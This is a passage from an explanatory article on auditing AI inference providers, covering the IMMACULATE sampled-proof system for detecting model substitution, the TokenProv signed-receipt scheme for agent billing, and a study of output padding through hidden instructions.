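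Finally, someone the customer trusts can run the request again and compare the results. This is simple for an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model would have to share its parameters. The comparison must also allow for rounding.

### Proving a small sample

Guo and colleagues reduce the cost by asking for proof on only a few requests. Their system, IMMACULATE, works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing the parameters.
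2. For every request, the provider records data about each choice the model makes, such as its scores for possible next tokens. It sends a hash of this record with the reply.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once a reply arrives, the auditor asks for proof.
4. The provider runs the committed model on the same request, forcing it to make the same choices as in the record. It then proves how far the recorded probabilities are from the committed model's.

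Forcing the same token choices matters because one rounding difference can change a token and, as a result, everything after it. With the choices fixed, rounding in an honest run causes only small differences. For Llama 3 70B, the total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions when the provider ran the model honestly at 16 bits, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for a much smaller model.

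The auditor flags a reply if too many positions differ. This test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the questions, and at least 42% of replies from smaller models. These rates are enough because false alarms are rare, at an estimated 1 in 100,000 or fewer. The researchers extrapolated this figure from a few thousand replies, none of which caused a false alarm. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test catches 1% of those, each audited request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many customers the provider serves.

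Recording the extra data reduced the number of requests a service could handle by at most 1%. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one, but a large service would have to audit very few requests. The prototype ran these audits in a protected area of an ordinary processor instead of producing purely cryptographic proofs. It therefore does not need special graphics chips, but customers must still trust the processor's manufacturer.

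They must also trust the auditor, and the provider must not be able to recognise the auditor's requests before replying. The statistical guarantee assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. The published hash prevents the provider from switching models later, but if the model is closed, the hash doesn't show that the provider committed to the model it advertised.

For token billing, the proof checks that the reported count matches the recorded choices. Guo and colleagues argue that overstating the count is a special case of running a different model, because it amounts to adding steps that do nothing. They did not test this experimentally.

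### Receipts for every call

One request to an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, may lead to many calls to different models through a broker. Even if every call has an accurate receipt, the final bill can be wrong. Suppose one call costs 5 cents and another 9. A broker that counts the second receipt twice and leaves out the first will charge 18 cents instead of 14, even though each entry on the bill matches a genuine receipt.

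Du, Feng and colleagues designed TokenProv to prevent this (*Where Did My Tokens Go?*, 2026). The customer signs an authorisation that sets limits on models, calls and spending. Whenever one party passes a call to the next, both sign a record of it, and the provider signs a receipt for the tokens and the charge. An auditor then matches each accepted call with exactly one receipt and recalculates the total. A provider can submit its own copy of the records, so a broker can't hide a call just by leaving it off the bill.

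A signature shows who issued a receipt but doesn't prove that the token count is right. TokenProv's design therefore also requires attestation or a cryptographic proof that ties the count to the model's run. The provider can postpone the proof by including in the receipt a commitment to the details of the run. If an auditor later selects that request, the provider has to prove those details and can't invent new ones.

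With signed receipts alone, TokenProv handled 94.4% to 107.4% as many requests as an unprotected service on five models, so any slowdown was within the normal variation of the shared hardware. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing before each reply. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs reduced the protocol's immediate work from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds, although the total work stayed about the same. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to submit a false bill with valid signatures.

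The proofs in the prototype cover only the accounting, such as whether the charge follows from the token count. Proving the model's run as well would take much more computation. The hardware test protected the key that signs the receipts, but the counting took place outside the enclave. The measured overhead therefore does not include proving how much hidden reasoning a model did.

Collusion can also defeat the audit. When the agent's software and the broker colluded to hide a call, the auditor accepted all 500 test bills. It accepted another 500 when the provider joined them and all the records agreed. Du and colleagues promise only that the bill is correct given the signed records that reach the auditor. Customers must also trust the shared ledger that stores the settlements, and the hardware or proof system they approve.

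An accurate count doesn't show that the customer needed the tokens. A provider could add a hidden instruction that makes the model write more, then report the longer output truthfully. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 services for this kind of padding in visible replies and flagged seven. Attestation could expose a hidden instruction if it covered the instructions as well as the model, and if the customer knew what the instructions were supposed to be.
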